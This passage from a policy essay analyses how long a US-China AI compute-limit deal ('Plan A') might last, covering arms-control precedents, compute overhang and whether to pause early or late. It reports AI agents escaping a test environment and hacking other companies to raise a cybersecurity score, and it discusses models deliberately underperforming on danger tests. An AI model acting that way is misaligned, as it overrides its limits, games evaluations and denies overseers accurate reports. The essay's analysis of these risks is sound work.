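Better monitoring does little to reduce the risk from elections, and that risk grows as the deal ages. In both the United States and China, a change of leader is more likely in the second five years of Plan A's deal than in the first. The deal begins in 2029, and a US president who takes office that January has to leave by January 2037. If that president signs the deal and wins a second term, their successor will take office in the deal's eighth year. Xi will be 79 at the Communist Party congress due in 2032 and 84 at the one after that.

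A government that left an agreement late would also have far more compute to race with. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 under Plan A and another hundredfold by 2040. Alexander expects that within a few decades anyone could train a dangerous system on the kind of hardware a university owns, and he thinks an agreement between governments that don't trust each other would then be impossible. That is a bigger problem for a twenty-year agreement than for a ten-year one.

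Events the negotiators never thought of would cause some of the trouble. GovAI's *Stable Agreements* gives the example of a business that rents a neon sign for years and then can't light it because of wartime restrictions on lighting at night. The contract is still valid but no longer does what the business wanted. Surprises like this would probably affect an AI agreement more often than most treaties, and each one would give the parties something to argue about.

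Plan A has no detailed procedure for settling such arguments. In its scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until they reach a compromise. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. If these disputes came up every year or two, even a small chance of failure in each would keep the hazard rate from falling far.

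The risk of breakdown may well drop in the first few years, as fragile deals fail and inspectors get established, but it seems much less likely to stay low into the late 2030s. A twenty-year forecast that extended the 3 or 4% risk of years six to ten would probably be too optimistic.

### Choosing comparable cases

One way to check the estimates is to look at how long similar agreements have lasted, but there are few of them. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analyses 128 arms control treaties made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% have no oversight. A compute limit with foreign inspectors in datacentres would be an agreement with independent verification, and most of those come from one period, with 17 new ones in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

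A stricter test of similarity is whether the agreement restrained something that at least one rival badly wanted. Six well-known agreements that have broken down pass this test. Five are the naval, nuclear and missile-defence agreements whose endings earlier sections describe. The sixth is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

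| Agreement | From conclusion to breakdown | Years | Approved by the US Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | February 1922 to December 1936 | 15 | Yes |
| ABM Treaty | May 1972 to June 2002 | 30 | Yes |
| SALT II | June 1979 to November 1986 | 7 | No |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 to August 2019 | 32 | Yes |
| New START | April 2010 to February 2023 | 13 | Yes |
| Iran nuclear deal | July 2015 to May 2018 | 3 | No |

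Together these agreements lasted about 100 years and broke down six times, which gives a hazard rate of 6% a year. That is almost exactly the AI Futures Project's ten-year figure, but the match means very little because the rate depends heavily on which agreements are counted. Without the ABM and INF treaties, it rises above 10%. The list also leaves out every agreement still in force. Adding just one of them, the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, would bring the rate below 4%.

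The dates are debatable too. New START counts here as broken from 2023, when Russia suspended it, rather than from 2026, when it expired. Lifland's estimate has the same problem, since half of the risk he estimates is of impairment, and people can disagree for years about whether an agreement is impaired. Counting only formal endings would put the five-year risk at 18 to 20%, or about 4% a year.

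A much larger set of cases gives a much lower rate. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's count of withdrawals from international organisations implies a rate of less than 2% a year per organisation, even if only half the organisations existed in a typical year. But membership of most of these organisations requires little, so the six arms agreements are the better guide, even though the sample is small.

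Four of the six agreements were between Washington and Moscow, so they are not independent tests. When relations worsened, several agreements failed close together. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2024) lists the American withdrawals from the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, followed by Russia's suspension of New START. Albertson's *Beyond New START* called New START "a hostage in the broader bilateral relationship" while the treaty was still in force. An AI agreement would depend on the relationship between Washington and Beijing in the same way. Its hazard rate might be 2% in a calm year and 30% in a year with a crisis over Taiwan, so a constant 8% would describe neither year well.

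### Who signs, and in what form

In the last column of the table, the four agreements that the Senate approved broke down at a rate of about 4% a year, and the two that it did not approve at 20%. This suggests that legal form matters a great deal, but part of the gap must come from politics, because an agreement too controversial for the Senate would be fragile in any legal form. The 20% is also very weak evidence, since it comes from only two agreements.

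Still, a compute deal would probably start in the weaker group. The Council on Foreign Relations expects American polarisation to make ratification of arms control treaties less likely. A recent American technology deal shows how weak an informal agreement can be, even between allies. Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed a memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy on 18 September 2025, with explicit conditions attached, according to BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*. The United States soon stalled it. American officials were unhappy about Britain's online safety rules, its tax on digital services and its limits on food imports, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Pauses Multi-Billion Tech Deal with Britain Over Digital Rules*. These disputes arose even though the memorandum didn't require either country to hold back its own AI industry.

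On the other hand, a US-China limit on compute would be so hard to agree on that both governments would have to want it badly, which should help it last. Chatham House (2026) finds that durable international regimes seldom come from foresight alone and more often follow a disaster, as new norms on nuclear safety followed the Chernobyl accident in 1986. If the two countries signed after an AI system had caused mass deaths, their agreement would start with public support that most of the six agreements in the table never had. Public fear of AI could fade, though, especially if the agreement worked and nothing else went wrong for ten years.

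A weaker agreement would be easier both to sign and to keep. In mid-2025, participants in Metaculus' open forecasting question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19% chance that the two countries would be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030, a 30% chance by 2035 and a 40% chance by 2040. These chances are higher than the 3 to 15% that Plan A gives its own proposal, partly because a treaty that only required companies to report large training runs would presumably count. A treaty like that might last for decades, but its survival would be weak evidence of how long governments would tolerate a real limit.

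### How far to trust the forecasters

The main estimates come from the people who wrote Plan A, but they have no obvious reason to push the estimates up or down, which is mildly reassuring. A low risk of breakdown would make Plan A look better than continuing to race. A high risk would also help their case, because it is one of their main reasons for preferring Plan A to Plan S, the full shutdown. Plan A says that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" (quoted by Hamamoto).

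Their forecasting record is harder to use, because predicting how fast AI improves on tests is a different skill from predicting whether a Chinese leader will let inspectors back in after a crisis. To its credit, the group graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* and published the result, which was that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast speed, according to Hamamoto. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures he uses to compare the group's plans.

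Outsiders disagree by much more than his error bars. One commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion thought that a very serious pause, in which governments also dismantled the chip supply chain, would probably last a very long time. He hoped that the great powers might get on as well in 2126 as France and Germany do now. That example is a good reason not to assume that today's rivalry is permanent. But his comparison starts in 1926, and France and Germany fought the Second World War within the next twenty years, so relations could also get much worse before they improve.

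At the other extreme, the National Institute for Public Policy's article against AI arms control predicts that China would sign an agreement and cheat, partly because of its record on trade agreements. If that were right, the agreement would be impaired almost from the first day, and a yearly hazard rate would be irrelevant. But China's trade record may be a poor guide, because trade rules are harder to check than the location of a large datacentre, and a tariff is a much lighter penalty than a race with the United States.

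For a strict compute limit, a 5 to 15% annual risk of breakdown seems defensible on this evidence. The agreement would then have between a 20 and a 60% chance of lasting ten years. An annual risk in the lower half of the 5 to 15% range is more plausible for a treaty that both parties in Congress supported, and one in the upper half for a personal deal between two leaders.

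## What a breakdown would cost

Suppose the United States and China agree on a compute limit in 2029 and the agreement collapses in 2034. The next year would probably be frightening, and much worse than if the limit had held. But the two governments could not have signed an agreement that was certain to last. Their alternative was no agreement, so the risk of a breakdown is a reason not to sign only if a breakdown would leave the world worse off than a race that never stopped.

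In Plan A's scenario, companies that kept racing would have built superintelligence in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that he expects it sooner. If superintelligence would otherwise have arrived by 2030, an agreement that failed in 2034 would still have delayed the most dangerous period by at least four years. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, describes the world after a failed deal as "right back where we started". If so, a failed deal would leave the world little worse off than if there had been no deal.

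If an agreement that began in 2029 broke down in 2034, the two countries could be worse off than when it started. They might have many more chips and trust each other less. The American lead might have gone, and companies would be restarting in a hurry. But safety researchers would still know what they had learned, and officials who had worked together for five years would still know whom to call. The monitoring equipment would still be in the datacentres, though a government that had left the agreement could remove it.

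The value of the extra safety research depends on what the agreement allowed. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that even a decade would probably be too short if humans did all the work of making superintelligence safe. He puts more hope in huge numbers of AI systems that can do research as well as people. An agreement that froze AI well below that level and then failed after five years would leave behind much less useful research than one that allowed such systems. Some of the research might also not apply to later systems if developers built them very differently.

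The reason the agreement failed also matters. If a war over Taiwan ended it, most of the war's damage would have happened even without an agreement.

Signing an agreement is a mistake if the risk added by a possible breakdown outweighs the risk removed if the agreement lasts. Suppose a race without an agreement has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, a lasting agreement lowers this to 10%, and the agreement has an even chance of lasting. Signing then reduces the overall risk unless a breakdown raises the chance of catastrophe above 90%. If the race instead carries a 10% risk and a lasting agreement lowers it to 2%, with the same even chance of lasting, signing becomes a mistake once the risk after a breakdown passes 18%. People who think the race is fairly safe therefore have more reason to worry about a failed agreement than people who expect the race to end in disaster.

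### How compute builds up

The most discussed way a breakdown could make things worse is through a compute overhang, which is computing power that builds up while an agreement restricts its use. Companies could use all of it at once when the restriction ends.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100 chips when an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, which would take those chips about a month. The agreement lets the company keep buying chips to serve its customers, and the number it owns doubles every year.

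| Years since signing | Chips owned | Largest one-month run with no agreement | Largest run allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 200,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 400,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 800,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 1,600,000 | 16 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |

If the agreement ends after four years, the company can use all its chips for one training run and jump to a model sixteen times the original size within about a month. Without the agreement, it would have reached that size by then, probably with better algorithms. The overhang is dangerous because the company skips the sizes in between. If it had trained models at two, four and eight times the original size, it would have had a chance to find and fix problems in each one before building the next.

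The world's actual stock of AI compute has lately grown faster than this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025, and four years of tripling would make the jump 81-fold. That pace may not last, since Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train better models. But much of the world's AI compute is already used outside the leading labs for things like image generation, robotics and recommendation systems, and a limit on training frontier models would not end that demand.

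### The dry tinder argument

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks Plan A would create an especially dangerous overhang. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to help people study the fire. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than before.

Plan A would hold back progress in algorithms from about 2030 while the stock of chips kept growing. Three years of roughly fivefold growth a year account for the hundredfold increase by 2033. A fourth year at that rate, followed by slower growth, accounts for a further hundredfold increase by 2040.

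The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, with a hundred times as much compute, the explosion would run 25 times faster (5 × 5), so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks. By 2040, it would run about 600 times faster and take less than a day. Both speedups are well above the tenfold one that Davidson asks about in the subtitle.

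Banned algorithms would add to the danger posed by chips. Under Plan A, companies would publish their new algorithms, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could start using the banned ones almost immediately. The number of companies and countries with enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion would also rise during the 2030s. Davidson worries that a single secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week, and that a government that feared this would be tempted to go first. The overhang could therefore help cause a breakdown.

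The speed matters because developers need time to notice and correct mistakes. Kokotajlo expects that they will need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps repeat some training runs with a different design. They could not do much of that in two weeks.

Readers of the Forethought essay objected that compute cannot speed up everything. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips allow more experiments at once, but each still takes a week. Suppose such waiting takes up a tenth of a year-long explosion, or about five weeks. Making the rest 25 times faster would cut the total to about seven weeks. Making it 600 times faster would cut the total to a little over five weeks, and no amount of compute could get it below five. An explosion in a single day therefore looks unlikely, but even five weeks would give two governments that have just stopped trusting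 each other very little time.

Another reason the hundredfold figure may overstate the harm is that it counts from 2030, which is right only if an intelligence explosion would otherwise have begun that year. Suppose AI research turned out to be harder to automate, and the explosion would have started in 2033 even without an agreement. At the pace of 2025, companies would by then have had 27 times as many chips as in 2030. Plan A would then have added a factor of about four, enough to make the explosion two or three times faster by the same rule.

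Davidson thinks the harm from a breakdown depends on how risky the race would be without a deal. If the race was already 99% likely to cause human extinction, a much faster explosion could not make things much worse. But suppose the race carried only a 10% risk, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion. Plan A could then supply the missing compute, and a breakdown would create a new danger. Davidson considers the added compute a serious flaw but is still sympathetic to the plan, because he thinks the world will have to slow AI down at some point.

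Plan A was written with this problem in mind. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a breakdown could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and that progress under the deal should therefore be reversible. The plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country could destroy the other's new datacentres if the deal ended, leaving both with roughly the compute they had before the deal. One author concedes that without such preparations, the extra compute could easily leave the world in more danger than if it had never slowed down.

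The paper argues for the extra compute because it may make AI safer while the deal lasts. Developers with plenty of chips can use inefficient models that reason in words people can read. With fewer chips, they might turn to smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody understands. Compute is also easier than an algorithm to keep away from a secret project.

This reply depends on the two countries destroying the datacentres, and even that would not fully restore the situation before the deal, because researchers would still know any published algorithms. If the banned algorithms needed a sixteenth as much compute, running them on the old stock of chips would have the same effect as having sixteen times as many chips.

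### Whether overhangs happen

Overhangs seem to be rare in other technologies. One researcher searched for cases in which progress paused and then jumped, and found almost none. The land speed record came closest. John Cobb drove at 394 miles per hour in 1947, and nobody beat him for about sixteen years. By the end of 1965, Craig Breedlove had reached 600 miles per hour in a car powered by a fighter plane's jet engine. Progress then slowed, and the record took another 32 years to reach 763 miles per hour.

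Battleships look like a better test, because the Washington Naval Treaty stopped countries from building most of them, but the evidence is inconclusive. The US Navy received no new battleships between 1923 and 1941, then ten in just over three years. The Second World War explains much of that increase, and the researcher who studied the question judged the naval tonnage figures too unreliable to settle it.

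Nuclear testing is a clearer example from arms control. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 under an informal moratorium, while their laboratories kept designing weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The world's nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, compared with a pre-moratorium high of 116 in 1958. The Berlin crisis was partly responsible, but the laboratories also had a backlog of designs to try.

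These examples suggest that an overhang needs an ingredient that keeps improving during the pause. Engineers kept building better jet engines for the air force while nobody was breaking speed records, and bomb designers kept working during the moratorium. In most other technologies, people stop making the ingredients when they stop making the product. An overhang can also form without a pause. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how the web spread quickly because people already had computers, and many already had modems.

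An agreement that limited training but let companies keep buying chips would meet this condition. AI companies could also use extra chips much faster than a navy could use extra steel, because the chips would already be installed and running. AI might even help to design its own replacement, which no jet engine ever did. The lack of past overhangs is therefore only weak evidence that AI would not have one.

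### Making chips and using them

The overhang largely disappears if the agreement limits how many chips anyone can make. In the example above, the company would still have its original 100,000 chips after four years, minus any that had broken. Its first run after the breakdown would be no larger than its last one before the agreement, and it would have to order new chips from factories that might have closed. The other side would probably have many months to respond.

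Slower chip production could also slow research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models AI progress on the assumption that spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. If that assumption is right, limiting chip production would reduce the overhang in both chips and algorithms. However, the model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so it cannot show how a production limit would affect the event Davidson fears most.

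Davidson leans towards limiting chip production at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could decide to build more chips later, but reversing a huge build-up would mean destroying very valuable property. A commenter on Forethought's site thought this approach would be worse than Plan A. Progress in software is harder to predict, and two governments would find it harder to agree on which research to allow than on how many chips to allow.

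A production limit also makes hidden chips more important. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 1.5% of existing chips would escape the inspectors. If the legal stock grew a hundredfold, those chips would equal only about 0.015% of it. If the legal stock stayed the same, they would remain at about 1.5%, and a secret project could do more with them every year as algorithms improved. So a production limit makes an open breakdown safer but secret cheating more dangerous, and the better choice depends partly on which is more likely. Plan A treats political breakdown as the greater concern, which favours limiting production.

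### Whether a second agreement would be harder

A failed agreement can damage trust without making another one impossible. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests, John F. Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Less than two years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 treaty, which allowed only underground tests. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so they no longer had to settle their dispute over inspectors. Reagan stopped observing the SALT II limits in November 1986. Just over a year later he signed the INF Treaty, which had much stricter inspections than earlier arms treaties.

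The Iran nuclear deal is a less encouraging case. Biden failed to revive it, partly because Iran was reluctant to give up its better centrifuges. The United States and the Soviet Union also gained lasting knowledge from the nuclear tests they ran after their moratorium ended, but they did not have to give up that knowledge to sign the 1963 treaty.

How an AI agreement ended would probably affect the chances of a second one. A government that gave proper notice and let the inspectors finish their work would have shown that it respected the exit terms. If inspectors instead found a secret datacentre, the other government would probably demand much stronger safeguards next time, such as switches that let it shut down the violator's chips.

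Fear could also lead the two governments to resume negotiations. Public alarm about radioactive fallout helped to produce the 1963 treaty, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had shown both leaders how close they could come to war. A renewed AI race might cause a similar scare. But the negotiators of the test ban had almost two years after the moratorium collapsed. If an intelligence explosion took a few weeks, it could be over before talks began.

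### Who would be ahead

The United States has much more AI compute than China today, but an agreement could narrow that lead before it failed. Plan A assumes that the United States has about 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 the shares would be 35% and 20%, reducing the American advantage from ten to one to less than two to one. Chinese companies could also read all the published American research. If the race restarted with the new datacentres intact, China would be much more likely to win than it is now.

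This is Davidson's other main objection to Plan A, because he thinks a Chinese victory would probably put one dictator in charge of the world. He does not think the objection outweighs the plan's benefits, but he would like a version that did more to preserve the current balance. Friedman doubts that such a version could satisfy both governments. The United States would be least willing to make the concessions that would attract China, and China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as a way to hold it back.

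A restart might also involve more than two countries. Under Plan A, the rest of the world would have 45% of all compute by 2040, up from 12% before the deal. Much of that might belong to American allies, but some could belong to governments that neither side controlled.

An agreement that froze chip production and kept research secret would instead leave the United States with a much larger stock of chips than China and well placed to win a new race. The United States would therefore have more reason than China to end the agreement, and China would know this when it decided whether to sign.

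However compute was divided, the country that chose the date of the breakdown would have an advantage. The Soviet Union had prepared for the end of the test moratorium and carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961, compared with ten by the United States. American tests in the atmosphere did not resume until the following April. That delay of almost eight months did little lasting harm, because both countries already had enough nuclear weapons to devastate each other. A delay could do much more harm in an AI race. If progress ran 25 times faster than before, a nine-day head start would put a country as far ahead as the United States is now, with its lead of about seven months.

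## Whether to act early or wait

An agreement with an 8% chance of breaking down each year has a 43% chance of lasting ten years. If the United States and China signed one several years before AI became dangerous, it might have broken down by the time they needed it. But if they waited for clear signs of danger, they might start too late, because governments need years to negotiate an agreement and more years to set up ways to verify compliance.

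Acting early here means putting a limit on compute into effect before AI can do catastrophic harm or take over the research that improves it. A government that waits would introduce the same limit at about the time AI can do either.

### The case for waiting

Most people who want to wait accept that governments should restrain AI at some point. They think an agreement will last only so long, so it should be in force during the years when AI is most dangerous. They also expect governments to have better evidence and more public support by then.

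The six arms agreements compared earlier lasted between 3 and 32 years, so it is fair to assume that an AI agreement would also end at some point. But age alone does not weaken an agreement. The ozone agreement became harder to abandon as companies adapted to it, and inspectors with three quiet years to learn their work might handle a crisis better. A fixed compute limit, however, burdens its members more each year, so after three quiet years both countries would have more reason to leave, just as AI became dangerous.

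There is broad agreement that slowing down is most valuable in the most dangerous years. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down late in an intelligence explosion. Going too fast is riskier then, and researchers have more capable AI to help them with safety and governance. But the late period could be very short. In one of the group's examples, companies racing at full speed take a year and a half to get from AI that writes all their software to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. On that timeline, a government that waited for the first milestone would have eighteen months to negotiate an agreement and start enforcing it, while the talks that produced the INF Treaty took six years.

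Evidence of danger builds up over time. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had until then been a leading advocate of faster AI. He said it had forced the company to pause its training, and later said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

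But the progress that produces this evidence also makes AI more valuable, so governments may become more reluctant to stop even as they become more worried. The evidence could also come from a catastrophe, or never come at all. After five years of warnings and no disaster, voters might reasonably conclude that the people who warned them were wrong.

### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

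In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate how long it is worth waiting to launch superintelligence, considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now have about 40 years left to live on average. Bostrom assumes that if superintelligence went well, it would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Judged by life expectancy alone, launching at once is better than never launching unless the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is above 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years works out to an average of 42 years.

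A delay can be better than either choice, because safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. But people also keep dying of ordinary causes while they wait. Let p be the risk of catastrophe from an immediate launch, and let research remove a share g of the remaining risk each year, so that r = −ln(1 − g). The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The best delay in years is then:

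t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best delay is zero. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives no delay if research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, because that reduces the risk too slowly to justify waiting. The delay is about nine years if research removes 10% a year, but less than two years if it removes 90%, because the research is soon finished.

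Bostrom then assumes that research speeds up once developers have the finished system, with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly rapid progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once the system is finished, and in some cases to move faster beforehand.

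If the world needs only a short pause, the limited life of agreements matters less, provided the pause comes at the right time. If an agreement has an 8% chance of breaking down each year and starts at the same time as a two-year pause, it has an 85% chance of lasting through the pause. If it starts three years earlier, the chance falls to 66%.

The model leaves out future generations, and this affects the answer more than any of the numbers. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper, which found that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom treats the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. That criticism is too harsh, since Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy, but the motto does suggest that reading.

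The model has a single decision-maker who can choose any launch date, which is a larger problem for an agreement between rivals. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has this much control, but he thinks the United States and China might agree to pause large training runs for a fixed period if neither was ahead when dangerous systems were about to appear, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest AI datacentres were idle. Even this short pause would require the two governments to agree beforehand on who could inspect which buildings.

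### The case for acting early

A government might not learn of a dangerous ability until months after a company created it, because companies use and test their strongest models internally before release. The escape of OpenAI's agents is some evidence against this worry, because it served as a public warning without causing a disaster. Governments can also act quickly at home. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. But China would have no way to check that they had obeyed, and no obligation to slow down too.

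Verification is a stronger reason to start early. Plan A allows about three years just to get monitoring equipment into the world's AI datacentres. Supporters of waiting can reply that governments could do much of this work before any limit takes effect, such as counting chips and testing the equipment in their own datacentres. But installing it in another country's datacentres would still require that country's consent.

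Commercial opposition to a pause is also likely to grow. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (MichaelDickens, July 2026) argues against waiting to pause until AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people. Such AI would be extremely profitable, so companies would lobby hard against a pause. It could also speed up AI research, and would probably help more with capability than with safety, because capability is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could do work that used to take a team of PhDs, inspectors would find it harder to catch secret research. By then, AI might also have changed society so much that plans made today would no longer work.

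The point about money is the most convincing. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026 while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Millions of shareholders would make a powerful lobby. A researcher in a garage is less of a problem for a compute limit, since even with a brilliant new algorithm they would still need chips for a large training run, though fewer of them.

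MichaelDickens gives the best objection to his own argument. Many Americans already dislike AI, and if it started taking their jobs, public anger might outweigh AI companies' lobbying. He hopes it would but would not rely on it. He also admits that by the time governments are ready for a pause "as soon as possible", AI may already have reached human level.

A first agreement can make the next one easier. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years, from 1982 to 1991, to negotiate START, their first treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year, between 2009 and 2010. They had fifteen years of inspections to build on, although the end of the Cold War must have helped too. An AI agreement that only required companies to report large training runs might give officials similar experience.

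Bostrom warns of the opposite effect. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. He also thinks those who call for a pause may lose credibility if nobody listens and nothing terrible happens. An open letter in March 2023 partly tested this second worry. Thousands of people signed it, asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No major company stopped, and the next models caused no catastrophe. Yet three and a half years later, the heads of several of those companies were themselves calling for a slower pace, so the failed appeal had not ended the discussion. A pause that actually took effect and cost companies money might leave more resentment.

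### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration. Suppose AI is dangerous for ten years, after which safety research has caught up. The hazard rate is 8%, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long its own deal would last. A dangerous year counts as protected only if the agreement survives to the end of it. If the agreement begins at the start of the dangerous period, it gives on average:

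0.92 + 0.92² + … + 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 6.5 protected years

If the agreement begins three years earlier, it first has to survive three years in which there is nothing to protect against. It has a 78% chance of doing so, which leaves about 5.1 protected years on average (0.78 × 6.5).

Suppose also that a breakdown does as much harm as losing two protected years, for instance because companies have built up unused compute. The later agreement has a 57% chance of breaking down before the danger is over, so the expected harm is 1.1 years and the net value is about 5.4 years. The earlier agreement has a 66% chance of breaking down, so the expected harm is 1.3 years and the net value is about 3.7 years.

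The early agreement is therefore worth about 70% as much as the later one. Acting early is better only if waiting would cut the chance of getting an agreement by more than about 30%. For example, if the two countries had a 10% chance of agreeing now, acting early would be better only if waiting lowered that chance to below about 7%.

Other assumptions move this threshold a long way:

| Assumption changed | Net value if governments wait | Net value if they act three years early | Acting early is better if waiting cuts the chance of an agreement by more than |
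|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 3.7 | 30% |
| Hazard rate of 5% | 6.8 | 5.6 | 18% |
| Hazard rate of 15% | 2.9 | 1.0 | 65% |
| A breakdown costs nothing | 6.5 | 5.1 | 22% |
| A breakdown costs five protected years | 3.7 | 1.8 | 52% |
| Even chance of replacing a failed agreement at once | 7.4 | 6.3 | 15% |

The last row assumes that a breakdown does no harm if a new agreement replaces the old one immediately. A 50% chance of immediate replacement has the same effect as halving the hazard rate to 4%.

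Of the three, the hazard rate matters most. Raising it from 5% to 15% a year, the range that seemed defensible for a strict compute limit, raises the threshold from 18% to 65%. People who expect agreements to be fragile therefore have much more reason to wait. The harm from a breakdown matters second most. If it were above about 7.7 protected years, the early agreement would be worse than none, but the later one would still be worth having unless the harm exceeded 11.5.

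Assuming a constant hazard rate may understate the value of early agreements. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of all agreements are fragile, with a 20% yearly risk of failure, and half are sturdy, with a 1% risk. An agreement that starts when the danger does still gives about 6.5 protected years, but the threshold falls from 30% to 20%. It falls because most of the agreements that fail in the three idle years are fragile ones that would probably not have lasted through the dangerous period anyway.

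The time needed to set up verification matters even more than the hazard rate. So far the example has assumed that an agreement works from its first day. If inspectors need three years to install their equipment, and the limit protects nobody until they finish, an agreement signed at the start of the dangerous period misses its first three years and gives only 4.0 protected years, compared with 5.1 for an agreement signed three years earlier. After subtracting the harm from breakdowns, the figures are 2.8 and 3.7. Acting early is then better even if waiting doesn't reduce the chance of an agreement, and waiting would have to raise that chance by about a third to be better.

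The two governments would do best to install the equipment early and start the limit when the danger begins. This would give the full 5.4, but they would have to recognise when the danger had begun. With the equipment already in place, a limit that started three years late would give about 4.2, slightly more than one that started three years early. But this comparison understates the risk of starting late, because it values every dangerous year equally. If an intelligence explosion went wrong in the first year, there would be no later years for the limit to protect.

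### Conditional pauses

With a conditional pause, governments would agree on the rules early but stop development only when AI passed a danger threshold. That threshold might be a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help. Developers could resume once they had shown they could control the danger.

This arrangement is easier to sign than an immediate ban because nobody has to stop anything they are doing now. When the pause came, researchers would have more advanced models to study. Part of Bostrom's paper supports the same idea. When he adds safety tests to his model, a rule that responds to the results does better than any fixed launch date, because developers can go ahead sooner with systems that keep passing and hold back those that keep failing. He notes that testing helps only if decision-makers let the results change their decisions.

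An agreement that does not yet restrict anyone should also be easier to keep. If its hazard rate were 2% during the three years before the trigger and 8% afterwards, it would be worth about 4.9 in the worked example, compared with 5.4 for perfect timing and 3.7 for an ordinary early agreement.

That figure assumes that both sides stop when the trigger is met, which is when they would have the most to gain by continuing. A conditional pause therefore postpones the commitment problem without solving it. Either side might drop the limits once they began to hold it back, as Reagan did with SALT II. If the chance that one side would refuse to stop were above about 17%, the conditional agreement would be worth less than the ordinary early one.

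The two countries could also disagree about whether a model had passed the threshold. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might make their models deliberately underperform on tests. It thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the models further on the tested tasks to see what they can really do. Auditors inside an American company could plausibly do that. Under an agreement between rival countries, foreign inspectors would have to work with a company's most valuable unreleased models, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. A trigger based on the size of a training run would be easier to check, but it would be a less reliable sign of whether the resulting model was dangerous.

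A simple ban is also easier for voters to understand, and violations are easier to recognise. Conditional pauses still look better than a strict limit imposed years too soon, as long as inspectors are in place before anyone reaches the trigger for a pause. Without inspectors, each side would have to trust the other to report its own most dangerous model.

### Whether political will is rising

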